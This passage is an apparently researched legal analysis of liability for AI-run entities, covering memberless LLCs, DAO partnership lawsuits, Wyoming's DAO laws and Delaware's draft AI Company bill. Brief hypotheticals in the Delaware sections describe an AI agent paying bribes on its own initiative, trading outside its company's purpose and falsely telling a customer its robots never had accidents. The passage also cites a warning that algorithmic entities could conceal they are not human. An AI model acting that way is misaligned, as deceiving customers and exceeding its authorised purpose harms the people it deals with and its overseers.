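The new directive does not remove limited liability either, so someone injured by the AI system of a small, uninsured developer may recover little. The victim's best chance of compensation may be a claim against a larger company that built the system into its product or imported it.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a state misses the deadline, victims there could be worse off, because people generally cannot rely on a directive when they sue a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, but they could not rewrite that law.

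Giving an AI system legal personality could also weaken these new rules. A developer could argue that the system was now a person responsible for its own acts and no longer a product. A legislature that wanted to create electronic persons and keep manufacturers liable would need to rule out that argument explicitly.

### The question after Europe's retreat

In July 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends law reforms, published a discussion paper called *AI and the Law*. The paper raised legal personality for AI as a possible response to cases in which an AI system causes harm and nobody is liable. It also discussed the risk that developers would use AI systems with legal personality to shield themselves from liability. It made no recommendation for or against the idea.

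Chesterman was more definite in the 2026 chapter, arguing that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an accident victim to seek compensation from the car, which might have no assets. Chesterman expects developers to build autonomy into their systems and then deny having control over them.

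For the near term, Chesterman would require traceable code from developers, strict duties of oversight and financial security for possible harm. He would still allow corporate structures designed for AI systems, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and the structures follow the same rules as other companies.

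## Companies without human members, and online organizations without a company

The European proposals would have needed new legislation. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that Americans can already get much the same result from an ordinary limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC is a legal person whose members have limited liability and can arrange its management almost any way they like. In Bayern's scheme, the company ends up with no members, and software makes all its decisions.

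A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that pools funds and makes decisions through software on a blockchain, a shared online ledger. Its participants usually hold tokens that let them vote. Several DAOs never formed a company, and people who lost money have sued to collect from token holders personally.

### How a company could lose its last member

Bayern (2019) breaks the technique into four steps in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then has the company adopt an operating agreement, the private document that governs how it is run. Under this agreement, the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides. Next, the founder transfers to the company any machines and intellectual property the software needs. Finally, the founder withdraws.

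Suppose the software sells cloud storage. After the founder leaves, the company still owns its servers and bank account, and can make contracts, sue and be sued. Bayern (2021) points out in *In the Company of Robots* that the software does not have to be intelligent, but a court must be able to verify what it decided. The software would also need a way to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default. The founder could arrange for one in advance.

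The first three steps are fairly ordinary. The fourth depends on what state law does with a company that has no members. Bayern (2019) reports in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that more than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act called RULLCA. Under section 701 of that act, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can change or remove this deadline, because the act lists the dissolution rules that an agreement cannot change and the deadline is not among them. The drafters' comment describes the deadline as a default rule.

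New York's statute gives a company that has lost its last member 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement" to find a new one. Virginia sets no default deadline for this, and it also lets a company start without any members.

A founder would need only one state to permit companies without members. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, including who its members are, so a memberless company formed in that state could do business in the others.

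### Would a court allow it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several pieces against Bayern's reading, thinks courts would not let such a company continue. New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so he argues that a company that loses all its members is no longer an LLC. He also sees provisions that put members or managers in charge, and New York's use of personal pronouns for managers, as signs that legislators expected human control.

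Bayern has good answers to most of this. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for companies that carry on temporarily without members. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, despite the statute's personal pronouns. The drafters of the model act deliberately allowed "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one. Even a dissolved company can sue, be sued and sell its property while somebody winds up its affairs, which may take years.

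But these answers mostly show that a company can lack members temporarily. A shelf company has no members only until its first one joins. New York's 180 days give the last member's legal representative time to continue the company and bring in a new member, so permission to change the length of that period may not include permission to stop looking for one. Scherer argues more broadly that a permanently memberless company would defeat the intent of the statutes even if it fits their words, and a court could reasonably agree.

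Bayern doubts that a court would have much reason to reject such an arrangement. In one example, a company run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. By the time the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company, the house is worth $390,000. Bayern asks what wrong the neighbours have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. The question is a good one, but the case is easy because nobody has been hurt. A pedestrian injured by the robot would have an obvious reason to challenge the arrangement if doing so could make the founder pay.

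The founder could also avoid the argument about memberless companies by forming two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and withdrawing from both. Each company then has a member, but neither has a human member. Corporate law usually stops shares held in this circular way from voting, but typical LLC statutes have no such rule.

Software can also control a company whose members are unable to overrule it. Bayern imagines a company with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 members, but 20 have promised in advance to vote no, so the software's instructions stay in force. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked company, but they rarely do, and someone would have to ask them to.

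These alternatives make Scherer's objection less important in practice. A legislature that wanted a responsible human behind every company would have to do more than require one member. Delaware's draft law for AI-managed companies still requires a member, but that requirement matters less than what the member must pay.

### What the founder would still owe

Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) quotes a standard statement of American agency law, under which a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way the user did not expect, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty tool. When a memberless company runs the program, the company is the user, so the technique could shield a founder who would otherwise have been the user.

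Withdrawing would not end the founder's direct liability for writing the software carelessly or releasing it knowing it was dangerous. But a victim who cannot prove fault by the founder, and has no product liability claim, could recover only from the company's assets. Veil piercing would also be difficult, because it usually depends on an owner's control, which the founder has given up.

The founder might not have to give up the profits. Bayern describes a version of the company that pays people who resemble shareholders economically but are not members and cannot vote. Under the model act, a member who withdraws normally keeps any existing right to payouts but loses the right to manage. A founder could therefore collect money from a delivery-robot company for years and not be a member when one of its robots hits someone. Someone who accepts a payout knowing that it leaves the company insolvent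 may have to return it, but that rule does not help the injured person if the company was thinly funded from the start and made its payouts lawfully.

Bayern considers only whether these companies can exist. He leaves aside whether they should, including whether they would make fraud too hard to police, given that fraud requires human intent. He points out that a memberless company would still be subject to regulation and lawsuits, and that a state could dissolve it, but none of this would give the company more money.

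### A warning and a more hopeful view

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, took Bayern's legal argument seriously and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, where having nobody to punish is an advantage. An algorithm could also use a company's legal identity to trade and build up wealth without revealing that it was not human. Bayern quotes LoPucki's warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the argument's premises.

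LoPucki saw little chance of controlling such companies once they existed. They could move to a friendlier state or country, and governments that earn fees from registering companies would compete for them. American governments often did not know who controlled the companies they had registered, so they could not tell which ones had no human controller.

The prediction about human survival is speculative, but the point about secrecy is much better grounded and also applies to human-run companies. The model act does not require an LLC to file its operating agreement with the state, so an accident victim may not learn that software runs the company until well into a lawsuit, and may never find the founder. In 2024 the United States began requiring many companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country.

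Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, were more hopeful in *Artificial intelligence and interspecific law*, a 2023 essay in *Science*. They accepted that LLC laws might let AI systems enter the legal system without human direction, but thought that giving an AI system a legal form could be useful because courts would then have something to act against. They preferred this to trying to ban powerful AI.

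Gervais and Nay explained the idea for general readers in Technical.ly's *AIs could soon run businesses*. A company run by an AI system would have to obey the law like any other, and a court could order it to pay damages or stop what it was doing. Gervais and Nay want developers to train AI systems on legal materials so that they follow the spirit of the law, and to build other AI systems that check for compliance. They also expect insurance to help. Businesses routinely require one another to carry liability cover, so an AI system responsible for keeping its company insured would have a reason to obey the law.

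A liability policy that a warehouse demands from a robot company may also compensate a pedestrian whom the robot injures. But the warehouse has no reason to insist on enough cover for every pedestrian, and an AI-run company that sells only to consumers might face no such demand. Training an AI system to follow the law should reduce accidents, but it does not provide money to compensate victims of the accidents that still happen. A legislature could combine the essay's approach with compulsory insurance.

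Nobody appears to have openly set up a company that has no members and leaves its decisions to an AI system. Bayern wrote in 2019 as if no one had yet used this structure, and no court seems to have ruled on it in a reported decision since. This is weak evidence that no such company exists, because operating agreements are private and a founder could name a false member. Still, most founders have little reason to try it, because an ordinary LLC with one member already provides limited liability and lets that member change the software's instructions and take the profits.

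### A hack, a regulator and an organization nobody defended

The bZx DAO ran software for lending and trading cryptocurrency. In November 2021 a hacker tricked one of its developers with a phishing email, obtained digital keys and stole about $55 million. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, customers who had lost money sued the DAO, its founders and some alleged token holders for negligent security.

The customers argued that the DAO was a general partnership. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they never meant to. The token holders could vote on how the organization was run and on what it did with its money. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego found these allegations sufficient. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* notes that the judge's reasoning covered people who held the DAO's voting tokens. The ruling,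 on a motion to dismiss, did not decide whether anyone owed the customers money.

By then the DAO had changed its name to Ooki, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, had accused it of offering leveraged trading without the required registration. The founders had earlier run the same business through an ordinary LLC. According to the CFTC, one founder told participants that handing control to the community would leave the business unable to comply when regulators asked it to. In September 2022 the LLC and its two founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO separately.

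Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. The CFTC had delivered its papers through a help chat box and an online forum, and the judge accepted this method. The judge also found that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, meaning a group with a common purpose that has not formed a company. In June 2023 the court entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website shut down.

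That judgment was against the DAO, not against individual token holders. In its settlement with the founders, however, the CFTC maintained that members of a for-profit unincorporated association are personally liable for its debts, and that anyone who voted with Ooki tokens was a member. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that holding people liable for voting would discourage them from taking part in governance, including voting to make the organization obey the law.

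### The investors in Lido

A proposal on Lido DAO's forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned that staying away from court had not helped Ooki, which lost by default and whose online services the government dismantled using orders against third parties. It proposed that a company called Dolphin CL respond for Lido.

Lido pools customers' Ether, a cryptocurrency, and uses it as a deposit to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. It keeps 5% of the rewards this earns. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's own tokens, which traded at around $2 each, in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued on behalf of everyone who had acquired the tokens since 16 December 2022, arguing that they were securities that Lido should have registered. If so, buyers would be entitled to their money back.

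The defendants had much more money than Samuels did. According to the complaint, Lido handled more than $30 billion of customers' cryptocurrency at a time, which would bring it roughly $50 million a year in fees. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of Lido's tokens, and Dragonfly had bought $25 million. Paradigm owned 100 million tokens, a tenth of those created. Samuels also sued a smaller investor, Robot Ventures. The investors mattered to the lawsuit because Lido's founders were abroad or hard to find.

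In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case continue. Dolphin had argued that Lido was just software that ran without human management, so there was nothing to sue. Chhabria disagreed, citing Lido's votes, treasury and more than 70 employees, and said its alleged actions were those "of an entity run by people".

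Dolphin's argument would probably still fail as to the owners if an organization used AI agents in place of most of those employees, even though it might seem stronger. California's test for a partnership is whether people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, and they can do that whether their staff are humans or AI agents. The argument would be stronger if nobody owned the business or had any say in it, which is what Bayern's technique is meant to achieve.

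The investors said that Lido did not work like a partnership because anyone could buy or sell its tokens, whereas California partners normally have to agree before a new partner joins. Chhabria pointed out that this is only a default rule, which the founders could have changed by an unwritten agreement when they set up the tokens. Samuels also did not need to show an explicit agreement to share profits, because such an agreement is evidence of a partnership but not a requirement.

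The outcome for each firm depended on what it had allegedly done. Paradigm had guided Lido's development, and Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly was a closer case, but it had used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens and was a useful partner. Getting involved increased an investor's legal risk, as it does for parent companies that supervise their subsidiaries.

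If the other three firms turn out to be partners, they will be jointly and severally liable for any judgment against Lido. A California partnership is a separate legal person that can own property and be sued in its own name, but treating Lido as a legal entity did not protect its members. Chhabria noted that they could have avoided this liability by choosing a different legal form, such as a limited liability partnership.

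### Which token holders are partners?

Samuels's theory covers only token holders who can take a meaningful part in running the business. Chhabria said the evidence might eventually show a smaller partnership, perhaps just the founders, or a larger one including everybody who voted or held a token. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a blog post on the ruling, says the line is hard to draw because every Lido token comes with a vote.

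Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, warned that even posting in a DAO's forum could now make someone liable. DL News quotes another commentator who called such reactions "overblown", and the treatment of Robot Ventures supports that view. If buying tokens was not enough for liability, a single forum post is unlikely to be. But a small holder who votes regularly cannot be sure of avoiding liability, and being sued is a burden even for a defendant who wins.

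The blog post also warns that someone who buys tokens later could inherit unlimited liability for old debts. California law largely prevents this. A person who joins an existing partnership is not personally liable for obligations it incurred before they joined, though they can lose the money they put in. The greater danger for a new token holder is a large loss that happens after they join.

Rulings in 2025 did not settle who the partners are. Donoho (2025), in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*, reports that in September the Lido court refused to send the dispute to private arbitration because the defendants had litigated for months before asking. A month later a federal appeals court reached a similar result in a case about the DAO behind Compound, a lending service. Donoho also describes a New York appeal in which buyers of unregistered tokens failed to hold an exchange's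 developers liable as sellers. Those developers had only written software that let people trade with one another, whereas Samuels accused Lido of promoting its own tokens.

### Wyoming's two ways out

Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a DAO register as a special kind of LLC. Its members then have the same limited liability as those of an ordinary LLC, whether or not they vote. They must act in good faith, but unless the DAO's documents provide otherwise, they owe one another no fiduciary duties (the strict duties of loyalty and care that partners and directors usually have).

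The original version of Wyoming's law let founders choose between management by members and management by smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. It allowed algorithmic management only if somebody could update the programs. Amendments in 2022 moved away from purely algorithmic management, and the law now puts either the members alone or the members and their smart contracts in charge.

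Wyoming's DAO law is narrower than Bayern's scheme, because it expects the company to have at least one member and code that can be changed. It also makes the company easier to sue, because a registered DAO must keep an agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers. Samuels, by contrast, had to notify Lido through a forum post, *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint*. Registration shields the DAO's members from liability, but the law does not require the company to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance, or to promise its customers anything in return.

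In 2024 Wyoming created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) for groups that do not want to form a company. A DUNA needs at least 100 members who agree to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. It is a legal person separate from its members and does not have to register with the state to exist. Members and administrators are not liable for its debts just because of their position, though each remains liable for their own wrongful conduct.

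A DUNA is a nonprofit, but it can run a business and make a profit, as long as it uses the profit for its purpose and does not pay dividends. It can also pay members reasonable compensation for work, including voting. These rules suit a DAO that maintains shared software, but they would be awkward for one like Lido, which planned to distribute revenue to token holders, according to Samuels's complaint.

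Both laws protect small token holders. Someone with $100 of tokens and one vote in ten million can do little about security and should not have to sell a house because of a hack. The laws give the same protection to an investor who has a tenth of the tokens and real influence over the business. Wyoming could have limited small holders' liability while making large holders pay a share of any damage the DAO could not cover, but it did not.

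Suppose a DAO uses AI agents to manage customers' savings, and an agent's mistake loses $10 million. The DAO is liable for the loss but has only $1 million to cover it. One investor owns a tenth of the tokens, worth $500,000 before the mistake, and helps run the business. If the DAO is a general partnership, customers can pursue that investor for the entire $9 million shortfall, and the investor must then try to collect from the other partners. If it is a Wyoming LLC, the investor loses at most the $500,000, and the customers must bear the $9 million unless they can show that someone was personally at fault.

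California's old rule for corporations would have produced a result in between, with the investor owing $900,000. In Bayern's memberless company, the customers would again collect $1 million, with no members to pursue for the rest. They could still sue the founder for releasing a careless design, if they could identify the founder.

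## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

Delaware is considering a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), that an AI agent would manage. An AIC would always have exactly one member, named in a public record, whereas Bayern's technique depends on removing a company's members. The AIC's member would receive the profits and would not normally owe the company's debts, but would have to keep the company properly funded, which could cost much more than it appears to.

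The draft, dated 2 June 2026, is written as a House bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It grew out of a resolution that became law in July 2025, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). The resolution directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a way to test AI agents. The commission's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes work by one of its subcommittees and by a group that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez had formed. Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news outlet, names the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz as the principal drafter.

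*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that no legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, and it still linked to the June text. Several states, including Wyoming, recognize businesses that run on blockchain software, but Quinn thinks Delaware's plan stands out because it would expressly let AI agents be managers. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in both houses because it imposes a tax and fees.

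### One member and an AI manager

The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on goals set in advance, without routine human supervision. The agent would manage the AIC, but the AIC would be the legal person. The AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

The member could be an individual or a Delaware company, limited partnership or statutory trust. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, which would rule out two AICs owning each other, as in Bayern's paired LLCs. An AIC that lost its member would have to dissolve. If it lost its AI agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The member could change the agent's training and abilities at any time, as long as a summary in the operating agreement stayed accurate.

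An injured person could more easily identify the owner of an AIC than the owner of an ordinary Delaware LLC, which does not have to name its members publicly. The AIC's certificate of formation would name the member, describe the business and disclose that an AI agent runs it. The company would also need a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware to accept legal papers, so a plaintiff would not have to serve a lawsuit through an online forum, as Andrew Samuels did with Lido.

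### A supervised trial

Delaware would start with a trial, which officials call a regulatory sandbox. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would choose the participants. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but the committee could grant one only if the agency that enforces that law agreed. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application, and nobody could appeal its decision.

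Each test could last up to 24 months. The trial would end 30 months after it began, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The draft contains no rule for claims still open when the Act expires, although it gives some claimants three years to sue an AIC after it dissolves.

Participants would remain liable for civil damages and would have to obey all criminal and consumer protection laws. An exemption could still weaken a victim's case, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, and an exempt company cannot breach that law.

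Only Delaware entities could apply to join the trial, so no individual could be a member while it lasts. Participants could test their AICs only with other entities, not with individual customers. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff. A shop like that could not take part, because it sells to the public. But an AIC could use robots to carry parcels between businesses on pavements shared with the public.

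### The shield, clause by clause

Under section 81-303(a), an AIC's debts are its own, and the member does not owe them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member". American LLC statutes use similar words, so this basic protection is roughly what an LLC's owner already has. Section 81-303(b) adds that failing to follow company formalities is not enough by itself to make the member liable.

Section 81-303(c) goes further. Someone injured by an AI-run company might argue that the company was merely the member's instrument, as claimants do in American veil-piercing cases, or that it acted as the member's agent, as the tin brokers argued. Neither argument would be enough if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act or omission. The member would therefore keep this protection even if the resulting accident made the company insolvent.

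If the AIC did not have enough money, section 81-303(c) would only let the victim try to prove the instrument or agency argument under ordinary law. It would not make the member liable. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, which summarizes an article by supporters of the plan, describes a stronger rule, under which a member that underfunds the company loses limited liability. That rule would be better for victims, but the draft does not include it. The draft also does not specify who must prove whether the AIC had enough money, which matters because the member can see the accounts and the victim cannot.

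Section 81-303(d) makes the member liable in two situations even if the AIC was well funded. One is where the member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. "Willful" has an unusually broad meaning here and covers someone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. But the member must still have used the AIC to break the law. If the agent starts paying bribes on its own initiative to win delivery contracts, a member that didn't know about them has probably not used the AIC for bribery.

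The other situation is where the member caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. This could make a member liable for inattention, for example if it never looked at the accounts and a parcel company's agent started trading cryptocurrency. The member writes the statement of purpose and has good reason to make it broad. The draft requires the statement to be reasonably detailed, so how broad it could be would depend on how strictly officials applied that requirement.

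Neither exception would help a pedestrian hit by a robot delivering a parcel, because delivering parcels is lawful and is the company's purpose. The pedestrian's best chance of getting damages from the member would be section 81-302(c), which preserves liability for the member's own conduct. A member that trained the agent to put speed before safety, or ignored reports of near misses, could be liable for negligence. Applicants must swear that they can shut down the agent, so a member that knew about a danger could not easily claim that it could not act.

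These clauses protect only the AIC's member. If another company developed the agent, the pedestrian could still sue that company for negligence or under product liability law. A developer that was also the member would be shielded as an owner but would remain responsible for its own work as a developer.

### The duty to keep the company funded

Under section 81-102(1), an AIC is adequately capitalized only if it meets five conditions:

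- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for its business.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets are worth more than its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum amount of capital.
- It holds at least that minimum in cash or in safe securities that it can quickly sell.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. The condition that the company have enough capital for its business is the most useful one for accident victims. A court could decide that an AIC with the minimum still had too little money for a fleet of robots on busy streets. John Walkovszky could not rely on a rule like this, because the New York judges thought the legislature should decide how much cover taxi companies needed. But the condition is so vague that even a careful member could not be sure of meeting it.

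An AIC could buy liability insurance but would not have to, and the draft does not specify whether a policy counts as capital. The company could pay its profits to the member as long as it still met all five conditions afterwards. A successful AIC could therefore earn millions and keep only a little more than the minimum.

The member's main obligation, in section 81-402(b), is to add capital whenever the AIC needs more to stay adequately capitalized. Section 81-403(a) makes the member liable to the AIC for any shortfall, and section 81-403(c) lets a creditor enforce that obligation on the AIC's behalf. The tin creditors had looked for a right like this against the member states but had not found one.

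### A $5 million accident

Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum at $250,000. An AIC that delivers parcels has $300,000 in cash, no other assets and $20,000 in unpaid bills. (All figures in this example are assumptions.) The company passes the numerical parts of the test because it has more than the $270,000 needed to cover the bills and the minimum. Suppose also that a court would consider this enough capital for the business.

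One of the robots then knocks down a pedestrian, who wins a $5 million judgment against the AIC. The member was not careless and did nothing that falls within the exceptions. If the shield works as it would for an LLC, the member loses only its investment, and the pedestrian can collect at most $300,000 (6% of the award) and has to share that with the company's other creditors.

But the judgment also means the AIC is no longer adequately capitalized. It now owes $5.02 million, so it needs more than $5.27 million in assets to pass the test. It has only $300,000, so the member would have to add just over $4.97 million. The AIC could then pay the pedestrian and its bills in full and still have the $250,000 minimum left. If the pedestrian can enforce this duty, the member effectively has unlimited liability.

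The duty might apply even before the pedestrian wins. The capital test counts contingent liabilities, which depend on an uncertain event such as the result of a lawsuit. Courts often value these by multiplying the amount at stake by the chance of having to pay it. If the pedestrian had a 40% chance of winning $5 million, the claim would count as a $2 million liability, and the member would have to add just over $1.97 million during the case.

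The member has a strong argument against paying. Section 81-303(a) protects it from the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", and covering the shortfall after a judgment looks much like paying the AIC's debt by way of contribution. If the member always had to pay, much of the rest of section 81-303 would also be pointless, including the exception for fraud and the question of whether the AIC had enough money at the time of the accident.

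The pedestrian could reply that the member owes this money because of its own duty to fund the company, not because it is liable for the company's debts. Ordinary LLC law already makes this distinction. An owner who promised an LLC $100,000 and paid only $40,000 still owes the other $60,000, despite limited liability. That sum is fixed, however, whereas the AIC member's obligation would grow with the company's debts. The pedestrian could also point out that a creditor's right to enforce the duty would be worth little if the duty ended as soon as the company could not pay.

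A court might require the member to replace money the business loses in normal trading but not to pay for a catastrophe. This compromise would give both sections some effect, although the draft does not define where normal losses end. The member's reading seems more likely to win, because the scheme as a whole assumes that members have limited liability and even requires an AIC to tell its business customers about it. But the result is uncertain, and in this example about $4.7 million depends on it. The legislature should settle the question before anyone forms an AIC.

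The member might also try to avoid contributing by dissolving the AIC, which it can do at any time. Under section 81-403(b), the member's own dissolution does not excuse it from contributing, but the draft has no matching rule for the AIC's dissolution. The pedestrian would have to argue that the duty to contribute had already arisen when the robot hit them.

### A member with no money

Even if the pedestrian wins that argument, the member may not be able to pay. A developer could form an LLC to be the AIC's member and put very little money into it. The pedestrian could enforce the funding duty against the LLC, but the developer would have ordinary limited liability for the LLC's debts. To reach the developer's money, the pedestrian would have to satisfy Delaware's strict test for piercing the veil or show that the developer was at fault.

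The drafters partly anticipated this. An applicant has to prove that it is adequately capitalized and that its AIC will be. The definition of adequate capitalization was written for AICs and fits applicants awkwardly, but the LLC would presumably need at least the $250,000 minimum on top of the money it put into the AIC. If the LLC still had $250,000 at the time of the accident, the pedestrian could collect up to $550,000, or 11% of the award.

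The draft requires this proof only in the application and does not expressly require the member to stay well funded afterwards. Once the committee had approved the test, the LLC could pay its spare cash to the developer, subject to the general rules against stripping a company of assets to avoid paying creditors. The committee could demand a guarantee from the LLC's owner as a condition of approval. Putting that requirement in the statute would be safer, because a committee with a 30-day deadline may not think of it.

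If the member goes bankrupt, it automatically stops being the member, and the AIC must dissolve because it no longer has one. The obligation to add capital survives, but the AIC has to compete with the member's other creditors for the money. The pedestrian's compensation would then depend on what was left in the two insolvent companies.

### Reimbursing the member

The pedestrian might also have to compete with the member for the AIC's money. Section 81-704 requires an AIC to reimburse its member for amounts the member incurs in a lawsuit because of its position as member. The only exceptions are for liability from breaching the member's duties of loyalty and care to the AIC, or from taking an improper distribution. There is no separate exception for fraud against an outsider, although it would often breach those duties, and there is no exception for failing to add capital.

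The AIC could also pay the member's legal costs in advance, provided the member promised to repay them if it turned out not to be entitled to the money. If the pedestrian sued both the AIC and the member, and the AIC spent $200,000 of its $300,000 on the member's lawyers, only $100,000 would remain for the pedestrian unless the member then had to put more money into the company.

Read literally, the section might let a member that lost a lawsuit over the missing $4.97 million seek reimbursement from the AIC. A sensible court would refuse, but the drafters could rule this out with one sentence. They could also make the member wait for reimbursement until the AIC has paid everyone it injured.

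### What the AI agent knows and intends

Fraud usually requires proof that the defendant knew a statement was false and meant to deceive. Both are difficult to prove when no human made the statement. Section 81-103 therefore presumes that both the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent has, or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

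Suppose the agent tells a customer that its robots have never had an accident, although its logs record three. The customer would not have to find a human who had read the logs. This is one of the best ideas in the draft, and it could be just as useful against ordinary companies that let AI agents deal with customers. But the words "can derive" probably go too far. A model trained on much of the internet could derive a vast number of facts if asked the right questions, and the draft does not explain how an AIC could show that its agent had not actually derived them.

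The presumptions cover the agent and the AIC, but not the member. They would help a victim win a judgment against the company, but to use the fraud exception, the victim would still need evidence of what the member did.

The presumption could also cause trouble with insurance. American liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured company expected or intended. If a robot took a shortcut through a crowd and any prudent person would have foreseen the collision, the insurer could argue that the AIC had intended it and refuse to pay. The legislature could prevent this by stating that the presumption does not affect insurance cover. According to The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, AICs would also be a new challenge for insurers of directors and officers.

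### More protection for customers than for bystanders

Before dealing with another business, an AIC would have to identify its member and disclose that the test is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it and that the member has a liability shield. The other business could then ask for a guarantee, insist on insurance or refuse the deal. If it went ahead, any dispute over the transaction would have to go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides cases without a jury.

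A pedestrian would receive none of this information and could do little with it anyway. Other safeguards also focus on the businesses that deal with the AIC, which is a larger problem. The committee must consider whether an applicant's plan would protect those businesses if the test failed. If a test does fail, the participant must report how it made sure they were not harmed. The application form asks about risks to the public, but the draft does not make protecting the public a specific condition of approval. These priorities should be reversed, because involuntary creditors need the committee's help more than businesses that can negotiate.

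One provision treats everyone except the member as knowing what is in the AIC's public filings. That makes some sense for a supplier that can look up the company before signing a contract, but no sense for a pedestrian who has never heard of it.

Records that participants give to the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Officials could share them with other agencies, and law enforcement could use them in court, but a journalist could not request an AIC's accident reports. The exemption would cover only the state's copies, so a victim who sued could still demand the originals from the AIC and its member. The member would have to keep those records for at least two years after the test.

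But a victim needs some evidence before suing, and reports of earlier accidents may be the best evidence that the member knew its agent was dangerous. Delaware could publish those reports with trade secrets removed. The draft lets the committee publish results during the trial, but the final report it requires is due within six months of the last test, which would be too late for many victims.

### The case for the AIC

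The main public defence of the plan is *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, a July article in *Fortune* by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026). John Nay, who co-wrote the 2023 *Science* essay on AI-run companies, is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that giving an AI system a legal identity makes its conduct traceable and creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They add that corporations and public benefit corporations also met resistance before they became common.

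This argument is strongest for an AI agent whose operator is hard to find, because an AIC's certificate would name somebody to sue. But forming an AIC is voluntary, and operators who want to hide would not form one. When an ordinary company uses an AI agent, people can already sue the company, which often has more money than an AIC would.

Zeberkiewicz was more direct, telling Spotlight Delaware that the incentive for businesses to join the trial was the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. He compared an AIC to any LLC, which people form so that its owners "are not automatically liable for the debts and obligations of the entity".

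An ordinary Delaware LLC already limits its owner's liability, without requiring minimum capital, a duty to add money or a public record of the owner. Its human manager can also leave most decisions to software. A developer that wanted only limited liability would therefore be better off with an LLC. The AIC's main attractions are its exemptions from other laws, clear authority for an AI manager and the clause that blocks agency and instrument claims. The draft requires much more of members than LLC law does, which critics overlook when they see it as a simple gift to AI companies.

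Supporters of the plan also have interests of their own. Norm Ai sells AI tools for legal and compliance work, which companies with AI managers would probably need. Norm Ai (2026) described the *Fortune* article as announcing a partnership with Delaware.

Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year from corporate taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees AICs could bring in. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so a small trial would raise almost nothing, but 100,000 AICs would raise $100 million a year. Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, according to Quinn.

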